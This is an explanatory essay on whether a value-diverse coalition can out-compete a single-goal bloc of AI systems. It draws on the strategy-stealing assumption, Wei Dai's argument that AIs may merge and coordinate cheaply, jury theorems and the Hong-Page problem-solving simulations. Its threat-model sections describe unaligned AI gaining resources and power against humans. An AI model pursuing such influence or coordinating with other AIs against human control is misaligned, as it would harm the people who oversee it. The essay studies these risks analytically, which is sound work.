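# Does value diversity help a coalition compete against a bloc with a single goal?

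## What is the claim that value diversity helps a coalition compete?

Value diversity is difference in what the members of a group ultimately want. It is distinct from cognitive diversity, which is difference in what they believe, how they represent a problem and how they try to solve it. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect a contest between a single-goal bloc and a value-diverse coalition. The bloc is a group of AI systems, or of their owners, that all pursue the same final goal. The coalition's members have different final goals but cooperate to gain or defend influence. The claim is that these differences can help the coalition compete, because it tries more strategies and is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. Most people who discuss this contest instead give the advantage to the bloc, because its members have nothing to bargain over and little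 reason to watch one another.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), sets out the standard form of the contest in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might then hope that, on average over the ways things could go, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving purposes that humans like.

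He credits the reasoning to Jessica Taylor. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as much influence as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties should end up with the same amount, so the humans together should hold 99% of the total.

That argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI can use to gain influence, a similarly sized human group has one that gains about as much. Influence here means flexible influence, which is resources or power, such as money or computing hardware, whose owner can decide later how to use them. The name comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetric game can sometimes use the strategy that was supposed to beat them.

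Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* gives the mathematics behind this claim. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed prize. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, and they may also depend on a fact about the world that the players do not know. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition that has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows its rivals' policy can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Setting k = 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

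The proof works by having the coalition copy its rivals' strategy. Suppose there are m rivals. The coalition splits into k − 1 teams of m players, and any players left over can do anything. Each team draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the rivals use, independently of the other teams. By symmetry, every team expects the same share as the rivals. With k equal shares, the rivals can expect at most 1/k of the prize, and the coalition gets the rest.

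The model treats a coalition as a set of players with a joint policy and does not represent their values, including what they want the prize for. The theorem is therefore a neutral baseline, in which influence stays roughly proportional to size. The dispute about value diversity is over whether real coalitions have more or less influence than this baseline, and by how much.

The baseline is also weaker than its frequent use might suggest. A plan that suits an owner of data centres may be useless to an owner of farmland, and Taylor leaves open how one party would translate another's plan to its own circumstances. A reader of the post pointed out that the guarantee cannot be improved, because in some symmetric games a coalition with nearly two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the prize. In other games, unity is an advantage. In one of Taylor's examples, the prize goes to everyone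 who picked the most popular of many possible actions, and a majority that secretly agrees on one at random takes almost all of it. Whether a coalition does better by sticking together or spreading out therefore depends on the rules of the game, and Taylor's theorems do not show which rules a real contest with AI would resemble.

### Where disagreement enters

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The ninth, "short-term unity and coordination", is directly relevant to values. AIs with easily stated goals could form one efficient coalition, while humans might be unable to form 99 coalitions to match it.

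Taylor's recipe requires people to coordinate only within their own group, not across the 99 groups, and only as closely as their rivals do. Even that is demanding, because if the world's resources were spread evenly over eight billion people, each group would contain about 80 million people, who would have to act together as closely as a set of programs that all have the same goal.

Wei Dai takes the worry further in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai thinks it likely that AIs will coordinate far more easily than humans can, for example by merging into a single agent whose goal combines theirs. AIs that start out with different values could then still end up as a single-goal bloc. Current AI systems cannot merge in this way, and the ability may well develop gradually, which would give everyone else some warning. Christiano offers remedies for human disunity,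 but in this line of thought disagreement about goals is still only a disadvantage.

The opposing claim adds a benefit. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. Varied groups judge and search better than uniform ones, because their members' errors partly cancel and because they find solutions that a uniform group would miss.
2. Spreading bets over several strategies helps a group to grow or to survive.
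3. Differences in values supply the kind of variety that better judgement, better search and spread bets require.
4. A single-goal bloc cannot produce that variety for itself.
5. The gain exceeds the coordination cost, which is the resources, time and missed opportunities that a group loses because its members must agree, monitor one another or guard against one another.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The first two premises don't involve values, so a case for diversity that stops there isn't yet a case for value diversity. Taylor's own proof shows why the step to values needs an argument. When the rivals act at random, the 99 teams that copy them do different things because each team randomizes separately, even though all the teams want the same thing.

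Value diversity helps a coalition compete only if the coalition does better than a group with the same starting resources whose members agree about what they want. A coalition with 99% of the resources might beat a bloc with 1% because of its size, even if disagreements among its members held it back.

### Values, beliefs and methods

Suppose a town council has to decide what to do about a river that floods. Two members differ in values if one cares most about keeping the farmland and the other about keeping the salmon. They would still disagree even if they agreed on every fact about the river. Two members differ in beliefs if both want to keep the farmland, but one expects a serious flood every ten years and the other every hundred. A good enough record of past floods would settle their disagreement. Two members who share both the aim and the forecast can still differ in methods, if one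 builds a computer model of the river while the other walks the banks and talks to the oldest farmers.

In real councils, differences in values come mixed with differences in what members know and notice. The member who cares about the salmon has probably spent years on the water, knows things about the current that the farmer does not, and notices different signs of trouble. If a mixed council chooses well, we can't tell from its success alone which difference helped. This makes it hard to apply results about other kinds of diversity to diversity of values. The best-known theorem in favour of mixed groups of problem solvers, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, assumes that all the solvers have the same goal and differ only in how they search.

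The distinction also affects what a bloc can acquire. A group of farmers who all want to save the farmland can hire someone to model the river or ask a member to argue for the pessimistic forecast. It is much less obvious that they could, or would want to, make a member care about salmon. The claim about value diversity has force only if that inability puts them at a disadvantage.

### What counts as winning

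Competitive success here means the share of resources a group holds at the end of the contest, which is close to what Christiano and Taylor measure. It is easy to confuse with growing fastest on average or with surviving, but a strategy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose a coalition and a bloc start with 50 units each. The bloc stakes everything on one technology, with an even chance of ending up with 200 units or nothing. The coalition spreads its bets and ends up with 75 for certain. The bloc grows faster on average, since its expected holding is 100, but it survives only half the time, while the coalition always survives. The coalition ends up with everything if the bloc fails and about 27% if the bloc succeeds, so its expected share is about 64%. The bloc's strategy is therefore better for average growth, and the coalition's is better for expected share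 or survival. Survival doesn't guarantee a large share, though, since even a small enclave that the winner leaves alone counts as having survived.

A coalition whose members want different things has to divide what it wins among their goals, while a bloc with one goal does not. A member with a tenth of the coalition's influence can expect to steer about a tenth of what the coalition wins. A coalition could therefore do well in the contest even though some of its members would have done better by joining the other side.

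Counting shares also assumes that the total stays fixed. Wei Dai, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, argues that it does not, using a game between two players, A and B. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. If both lose, both get 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys both players. If A passes, B gets the same options, except that the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has an even chance of winning.

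If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders at once. B wins without anyone pressing the button, because B can credibly threaten a disaster that A has more reason to avoid. A cannot copy this strategy unless it stops caring about the outcome in which B wins. A value-diverse coalition would have the same weakness if some of its members found the bloc's victory tolerable.

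Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Dai, argued that the contest would be close to fixed-sum once people had almost completely solved alignment, at least for those who care mainly about resources in the very long run. Dai answered with a model in which two players each own half a galaxy, and each burns half of what it has in a race for a second galaxy. They split the second galaxy evenly, as the symmetry argument predicts, but each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of the whole one it would have had after a peaceful division. The race has destroyed a quarter of the total. Greenblatt guessed that a real race into space would waste only a small fraction of the resources, because fast probes take few resources to build and launch, though he said he had not looked into it seriously. Share is still the natural measure for comparing a coalition with a bloc, but it doesn't count what the contest destroys.

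### Who has made the claim

No known publication makes the full argument about AI with all five premises, but some authors have defended parts of it.

Among work on AI, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) comes closest to claiming that value diversity helps a coalition compete. The three, all members of a research team at Google, reject the idea that a single mind will improve itself until it dominates everything. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from large societies of humans and AI systems, in which conflict is one of the resources. They also want governments to deploy AI systems with "distinct, explicitly invested values", such as transparency or due process, to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. Their argument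 here is about oversight, and it rests on the principle that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They do not address whether a coalition with mixed values would out-compete a bloc with one goal.

Some of their evidence counts against the claim. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, simulate debates among different perspectives, and that these debates partly explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. The models did this more when developers rewarded them only for accuracy. If these findings are right, they support the idea that variety improves reasoning, but they also suggest that one system with one training objective can produce useful variety by itself, contrary to the fourth premise.

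The economist Robin Hanson makes a case for variety that comes closer to values, though his subject is human civilisation. *Our Big Oops* argues that culture stays workable only with enough variety and selection to keep up with a changing environment and with culture's own tendency to drift. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and when one went wrong its neighbours soon replaced it. Now the world has something close to a single elite monoculture, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson exempts technology and business practices, which individuals can vary easily and which are improving at record rates. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone. He was still making the argument in an October 2026 post on how civilisations might adapt by some means other than "mass death and fragmentation".

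*Our Big Oops* mentions AI only in passing, saying that human-level AIs would add to the selection pressure on cultures only if they were free to evolve cultures of their own. Hanson's test is survival over centuries, and his mechanism differs from the one a coalition would need. In his account, variety helps civilisation as a whole because failed cultures disappear and others replace them, which doesn't help the cultures that fail. To benefit in the same way, a coalition would have to let its losing members disappear, and members who foresaw that might not join. Hanson also concedes that breaking the world into many insular groups would greatly reduce innovation. On current trends, he expects the world to be inherited by small, insular religious communities such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling in size every twenty years. Shared values hold these communities together,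 so they resemble the single-goal bloc much more than the coalition.

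## When does a varied group judge better than its members?

The case for value diversity starts from the premise that varied groups judge better than uniform ones, because their members' errors partly cancel. For numerical guesses, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of this effect. The result is called the diversity prediction theorem and is usually credited to Scott Page.

### The diversity prediction theorem

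Suppose n people guess an unknown number θ. Person i guesses sᵢ, and the group's answer is the average guess, c. If we measure errors by their squares, then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is the variance of their guesses, which measures how spread out the guesses are.

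The proof splits each person's error into two parts, sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ). Squaring gives (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². Across all members, the middle term averages to zero, because c − θ is the same for everyone and the deviations sᵢ − c average zero. The average squared individual error is therefore the variance plus the group's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

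Here are two groups guessing a quantity whose true value is 100:

| Guesses | Group's average | Average squared individual error | Variance of guesses | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 110, 130 | 110 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
| 90, 110, 190 | 130 | 2,766.7 | 1,866.7 | 900 |

The second group's guesses have seven times the variance of the first group's, and its squared error is nine times as large. Moving one guess from 130 to 190 increased the variance by 1,600 but increased the average individual squared error by 2,400.

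The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any set of guesses. It doesn't imply that adding diversity lowers error, though *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that people sometimes read it that way. Adding diversity would lower the group's error if the average individual error stayed fixed. Suppose the person in the first group who guessed 110 had guessed 90 instead, which is just as wrong but in the other direction. The average individual error would still be 366.7, the variance would rise to 355.6, and the group's squared error would fall from 100 to 11.1. But the average individual error and the variance both depend on the same guesses, so a change in one usually changes the other. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with two guessers in which the variance rises from 0.04 to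 0.14 and the group's squared error becomes more than forty times larger.

Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page said that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its diversity is small. The second group in the table is a counterexample. But in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, Page rightly advises against picking the most diverse three people from a class to make a prediction. A group's squared error can't be negative, so the variance of its members' predictions can't exceed their average squared error. A very diverse group must therefore have very inaccurate members.

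The identity also guarantees less than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that it ensures only that the group's squared error is no greater than its members' average squared error, not that the group beats most of its members. In the second group, for example, two people are off by 10 and the group is off by 30.

### Correlated errors

The identity applies to one set of guesses after the truth is known. Anyone assembling a group has to consider errors in advance, so it matters a great deal whether the members tend to err in the same direction at the same time.

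Suppose there are N judges. Each is unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many questions, and each has the same error variance σ². The errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, a number that is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. N judges contribute N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is that total divided by N²:

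[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. When ρ is positive, one can think of each judge's error as the sum of a part common to all judges, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part specific to that judge. Averaging shrinks only the specific part.

A group of M independent judges would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two expressions equal gives

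M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.6, a hundred judges are equivalent to 100/60.4, or about 1.7, independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, they are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8. A group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges. Two judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 are as good as an unlimited number whose errors correlate at 0.6.

This is the strongest mathematical support for the idea that a coalition could judge better than a bloc. If a bloc runs a million agents on one base model (the trained AI model they all share), and their errors correlate strongly, the large number of agents improves its judgement very little. Researchers have to measure how strongly such errors correlate.

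The formula also shows how much less accurate the members of a varied group can be before the group loses its advantage. A hundred judges with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6 have a group variance of 0.604. A hundred judges with ρ = 0.2 have the same group variance if each has an error variance of about 2.9, which makes their typical error 1.7 times as large. If their errors are larger than that, the more uniform group judges better.

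The assumption that judges are unbiased is a strong one, however. If every judge guesses too high by b on average, the expected squared error of the group's average is b² plus the variance above. Adding judges with the same bias does not reduce b², but adding judges who tend to guess too low can.

An experiment on counting shows that a judge may gain little from consulting near-copies of itself. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks in each of 60 trials and asked how many they had seen. Averaging several responses from one person beat a single response, and averaging across people was better still. In a second experiment, participants first did 12 practice trials with feedback. They became much more accurate, but each person's answers were so similar that averaging them no longer helped,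 while averaging across people still did. Presumably this gain came from differences in how people saw the display and guessed at numbers, not in what they valued.

### From estimates to votes

Groups often vote instead of averaging, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose three investors expect a deal to return 2%, 2% and 11%, and each would accept any return above 4%. Their average estimate is 5%, which favours the deal, but they would vote it down by two to one. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) points out that "a number is not in itself a decision", and that earlier studies had shown only that people's numerical estimates improve when they influence one another.

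The classic result about voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above 1/2, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

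The second part follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large group, the share of correct votes will almost certainly be close to p, and since p is above 1/2, the majority will be right. If p is 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. For the same reason, large groups are almost always wrong if p is below 1/2.

Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their errors will still be correlated if they have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same stuffy room. Suppose the evidence is sound in three quarters of cases and misleading in the rest, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right when it is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, and the correlation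 between any two voters' errors is only 0.125. But a majority vote of 101 people is now right only about 75% of the time instead of 98%, because the majority is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it isn't.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for such cases. It assumes that votes are independent once we hold fixed everything that influences more than one voter, and that voters are, in a precise sense, competent more often than incompetent. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit, which is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the right answer plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. In the example, the limit is 75%.

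Without the condition on competence, adding voters can make the group's judgment worse. Suppose the evidence is misleading in 60% of cases, and each voter then has a 40% chance of being right. In the other cases the evidence is very clear, and each voter has a 90% chance. A single voter is again right 60% of the time, but a very large group is right only 40% of the time.

A group can also judge worse than its best member when abilities are unequal. If someone who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. This is a disadvantage for a coalition that has to give every member a vote to hold together.

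In these models, diversity means independence between judgements. Members needn't differ in ability, since two people can be equally reliable for different reasons. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second way diversity can help, before the vote. Members with different evidence and ways of thinking have more to tell one another. Sharing it will make their judgements more alike, but each judgement may draw on broader evidence and reasoning. The theorems about independence can't by themselves show whether that exchange is worth the loss of variety.

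### Experiments with partisan crowds

*Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2020) describes the usual worry about such exchanges, which is that people who share information start to make the same mistakes and the crowd becomes less accurate. Political questions seem especially prone to this, since people may distort the facts to suit their side. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) tested this with 1,120 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats.

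The researchers asked factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. They put participants in single-party groups of 35 and linked each person to four others. After answering, each participant saw the average answer of those four and could revise. They did this twice, so everyone gave three estimates.

The groups became more accurate. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) pooled the eight questions and expressed each group's error as a percentage of the true value. The error of the group average fell by about 33 percentage points between the first and third estimates, with a standard error of about 7. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer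 together even though the parties had no contact with each other.

The fall in group error is the more informative of these results. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) rearranges the diversity prediction theorem to show that the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. If people guess 90, 110 and 130 and then all settle on 110, the average individual squared error falls from 366.7 to 100, but the group's average stays at 110, so its error doesn't change. Some of the individual gain in any experiment like this can therefore come from people moving towards one another.

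The group average improves when the people who were closest to the truth move least. Suppose the true value is 100 and the guesses are 100, 100 and 160, which average 120. If the first two people keep their guesses and the third moves to 130, the average falls to 110. The variance, which measures the group's diversity, drops from 800 to 200, and the group's squared error drops from 400 to 100. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern in human crowds, where accurate people gave less weight to what others thought.

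The result counts somewhat against the claim about value diversity. Groups whose members shared a party, and so presumably many political values, corrected much of their error without hearing from the other party. These groups still had plenty of cognitive diversity, because members of one party know different things and differ in how confident they are. But the experiment did not compare single-party groups with mixed ones, so a mixed group might have done better.

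Whether mixing the parties improves a crowd's estimate depends on which way each party errs. On unemployment under Obama, both parties guessed too high, and Republicans guessed higher. Suppose the true figure is 5, Democrats guess 8 on average and Republicans 12. An evenly mixed crowd would say 10, which is better than the Republicans' answer and worse than the Democrats'. Mixing can beat both parties only if their average guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth.

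Evidence on politically mixed groups is more divided. *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) starts from earlier findings that exposure to opposing political views can make bias worse. Damon Centola, who co-wrote this study and the one on single-party groups, summarised the result in the university's statement by saying that in "properly designed" networks, contact between Democrats and Republicans can eliminate polarisation and improve both sides' understanding of climate change.

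How members share their judgments seems to matter a lot. In *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), people of all partisan leanings judged whether news items were true. Some exchanged yes-or-no verdicts and others exchanged probabilities. Those who exchanged probabilities were more likely to revise their judgments in the right direction, and the gap between the parties shrank, whereas it persisted among those who exchanged verdicts. On two topics, one of them terrorism, no group that exchanged verdicts got better at classifying the news, and the chance that a group would improve was more than 50 percentage points higher with probabilities. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a probability shows how sure someone is, which may let a group give more weight to its better-informed members.

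Still, discussion does not reliably help. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how the first guesses are distributed, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

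Chuang and colleagues also ran the partisan experiment on AI agents that played Democrats and Republicans. With detailed personal histories, agents running on ChatGPT reduced their group error by about 8 percentage points, compared with 33 for the humans. When the researchers told the agents to reason step by step first, the reduction was only about 1 point. The models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer models.

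### A shared question and honest answers

All of this mathematics assumes that the members are estimating the same thing, the single θ in the diversity prediction theorem. That assumption is often false when members differ in values, and the same algebra then gives a less favorable result.

Suppose the town council with the flooding river has to choose the height of a barrier, and two members propose 2 metres and 4 metres. If both want the height that would best protect the farmland, and that height is 3 metres, their errors cancel and the average is right. Now suppose the first member cares about salmon and the second about farmland, and each has correctly proposed the height that best serves that goal. The average is still 3 metres, but it is now a metre away from what each of them wants.

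Let θᵢ be the best outcome by member i's values. If the group settles on c, the average squared distance between c and what the members want is the squared distance from c to the average θᵢ, plus the variance of the θᵢ. The prediction theorem subtracts variance from the members' average error to get the group's error, but here the variance is a loss that remains even if the members know all the facts and choose the best possible compromise.

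Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial philosophical premise of jury theorems. A vote about what to do might be right or wrong in this sense if there are moral facts, or if a society has already settled on some standard. Otherwise, a vote between people with different values may only record how many people want each outcome. According to the same entry, the real problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election might be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and the correct answers could differ.

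People with different values can still pool their estimates of facts, such as how high the river will rise or how much computing hardware a rival owns, and a value-diverse coalition could use the mathematics for those estimates. But the formulas also assume that every guess is sincere, and the council member who wants a low barrier has a reason to forecast a small flood. Joshua Becker noted that participants in the partisan experiment were motivated to be accurate, and that more research was needed to learn what happens when a group wants to stir up controversy instead.

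## Do varied groups find better strategies?

A coalition has to find strategies as well as judge them, and variety can also help it find them. When one member runs out of ideas, another who searches differently may be able to continue. Hong and Page made the best-known argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which appeared in 2004. They used a computer simulation and a theorem, both of which critics have attacked.

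### The ring of solutions

The problem in the simulation is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point represents a possible solution with a random value between 0 and 100. Neighbouring points have unrelated values, so this is an extreme case of a rugged problem, in which small improvements can lead to a dead end at one of many local best solutions.

Each agent has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. The agent looks ahead by its first step size and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same from its current position with its second step size, then its third, then its first again. It stops when none of the three leads to a higher value.

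The members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Suppose a team starts at point 50, which is worth 40, and its first member can take steps of 1, 4 or 11. Point 51 is worth only 35, but point 54 is worth 70, so the first member moves there. It then gets stuck, because the three points it can reach from 54 are all worth less. A second member, with steps of 3, 7 and 12, takes over at 54 and moves to point 57, which is worth 88. It can't improve on that, but the first member can, by taking a step of 4 to point 61, which is worth 93. The turns continue until no member can improve, so a team gets stuck only where every member would be stuck.

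The score of an agent or a team is the average value it ends on, taken over all 2,000 starting points. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 when they worked alone, and ten agents picked at random averaged 85.6. As teams, the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten scored 94.7. Averages over 50 runs show the same pattern:

| Team size | Step sizes | Team of best agents | Team of random agents |
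|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 1 to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Hong and Page say this happens because the best agents are similar. On any given ring, a few step sizes happen to work well, and the top agents share them, so they get stuck in the same places. When teams have 20 members, the team of top agents includes some from further down the ranking, which makes it more varied and halves the random team's lead. Allowing step sizes up to 20 raises the number of possible agents to 6,840 and widens the lead.

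In this setting, choosing members at random lowers a team's average individual score by only about 1.5 points, because the worst agent is only three points behind the best. Working in relay then adds about 9 points to the random team's average and about 6 to the best team's. In a field where the top performers are far better than the rest, random selection would lower the average much more.

### The theorem

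Hong and Page also prove a theorem, which assumes that:

1. An agent never ends on a worse solution than it started from, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing.
2. No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best one, some agent in the pool would move away from it.
4. One agent has a higher average score than any other.

The theorem concerns agents drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. It states that, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and a larger N such that a team of N₁ randomly drawn agents does better than a team of the N₁ best agents from a random draw of N.

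A small example from Romaniega shows how the proof works. There are four solutions and three agents:

| Start | Value | Agent 1 ends on | Agent 2 ends on | Agent 3 ends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Agent 1 is the best, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. Together, the three always reach d, the best solution. For example, from a, Agent 1 moves to b, Agent 2 to c, and Agent 1 to d. A large enough random team will almost certainly include all three agents, in which case it will always find the best solution. The rival team is made up of the best agents from a far larger draw. That draw will contain enough copies of Agent 1 to fill every place on the team, and if this team starts at b, it stays there.

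### Is the theorem trivial?

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has two solutions tied for second best. One agent moves from the first to the second, another moves back, and a third is stuck at both. Each solution has an agent who would leave it, as the theorem requires, but the team only moves between the two and never reaches the best solution. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value repairs the proof.

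She argues that the repaired theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. They guarantee that all the agents together always succeed and that copies of the best agent sometimes fail, so the whole set beats the copies. In her example, a die is thrown to choose among six agents. Fifty throws almost certainly give a team that includes all six, and 10,000 throws give enough copies of the best agent to fill a team of fifty. Hiring doesn't work this way, because an employer with six applicants can't choose fifty of them, yet Page had presented the theorem as a guide to picking two hundred employees from a pool of thousands.

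Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she had not appreciated how social scientists use mathematics. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, agree with the defenders about the missing assumption. They say the correction is minor and that Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book. Hong and Page had written that identical top performers are an artefact of the simple version they published. In a more general version, the best agents are only similar.

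A theorem that follows easily from its assumptions can still be useful if they describe something real, but this theorem's assumptions don't even describe the simulation. Thompson points out that when step sizes go up to 20, every agent will get stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest point lies within the next 20 places. The chance that it does is about 1% on a random ring of 2,000 points. The theorem therefore can't explain why the random teams won, so Grim and colleagues treat the simulation as the main evidence.

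The objection about copies is weaker when the competitors are software. Thompson herself notes that algorithms, unlike people, can be exact copies of each other, and that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. A bloc that ran identical programs would be close to the theorem's team of clones, although it might not have to run them identically.

### Randomness or coverage

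Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but argued that the random teams won because they were random. Computer scientists have known for decades that adding randomness can improve an algorithm. If diversity were the cause, a team chosen to be as diverse as possible should do even better than a random one. She built several such teams, using Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and all of them scored below the median of 200 random teams. Kuehn rejected most of her criticisms but thought her point about randomization had considerable value.

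Whether varied groups find better strategies depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page measure the difference between two agents as the share of positions in which their step sizes differ. By this measure, (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are as different as two agents can be, although they use the same three step sizes. Ten agents with the steps (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on through (10, 1, 2) would get the maximum diversity score while using only 10 of the 20 available step sizes. Ten random agents would use about 16 on average.

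In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) defended diversity as the explanation, arguing that Thompson's objection fails and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, tested the idea directly. They used a fixed rule to build teams whose members' step sizes covered as much of the available range as possible, and these teams did significantly better than random ones.

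Thompson's own data fit this explanation. She printed the ten best agents from one of her runs and ten random ones. The ten best use only 10 different step sizes between them, while the random ten use 19. Random selection seems to have helped because it is an easy way to get broad coverage.

### Problems with more structure

An agent that does well on one random ring has no advantage on the next. When Grim and colleagues listed the nine best agents on each of several rings, the step sizes 4 and 12 appeared in all nine agents on the first ring but in none of the nine on the second or third. They therefore suggest calling these agents lucky rather than expert, since an expert should do well on new problems of the same kind.

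To model expertise, the researchers made the rings smoother. They gave random values only to points some distance apart and joined them with straight lines. The smoothing factor is the average distance between those points. With no smoothing, they confirmed the original result. Over 1,000 rings, nine random agents averaged 94.82 and the nine best averaged 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. The random team's lead disappeared at a smoothing factor of about 4, and above that the best agents won narrowly. At a factor of 6, the best agents scored 0.760 and the random team 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

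Some agents also now performed well across problems in general. Once the smoothing factor reached 5, nearly all the best agents had both 1 and 12 among their step sizes. A step of 1 lets an agent climb the slope it is on, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of crossing a valley. The members of a team of such experts share many of the same steps, but those steps work on most problems of that kind.

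The random teams regained the advantage when Grim and colleagues allowed step sizes up to about three times the smoothing factor, because there were more useful approaches for the experts to miss. The way a team works together also matters. In a "tournament", all the members search from the same point at once, then continue from the best point any of them found. Grim and colleagues found that tournaments strongly favoured the random teams once step sizes went above 10, although Hong and Page had reported that their findings did not seem to depend on how teams worked together. Larger teams also favoured random selection, and teams that mixed experts with random agents often did better than teams of either kind alone.

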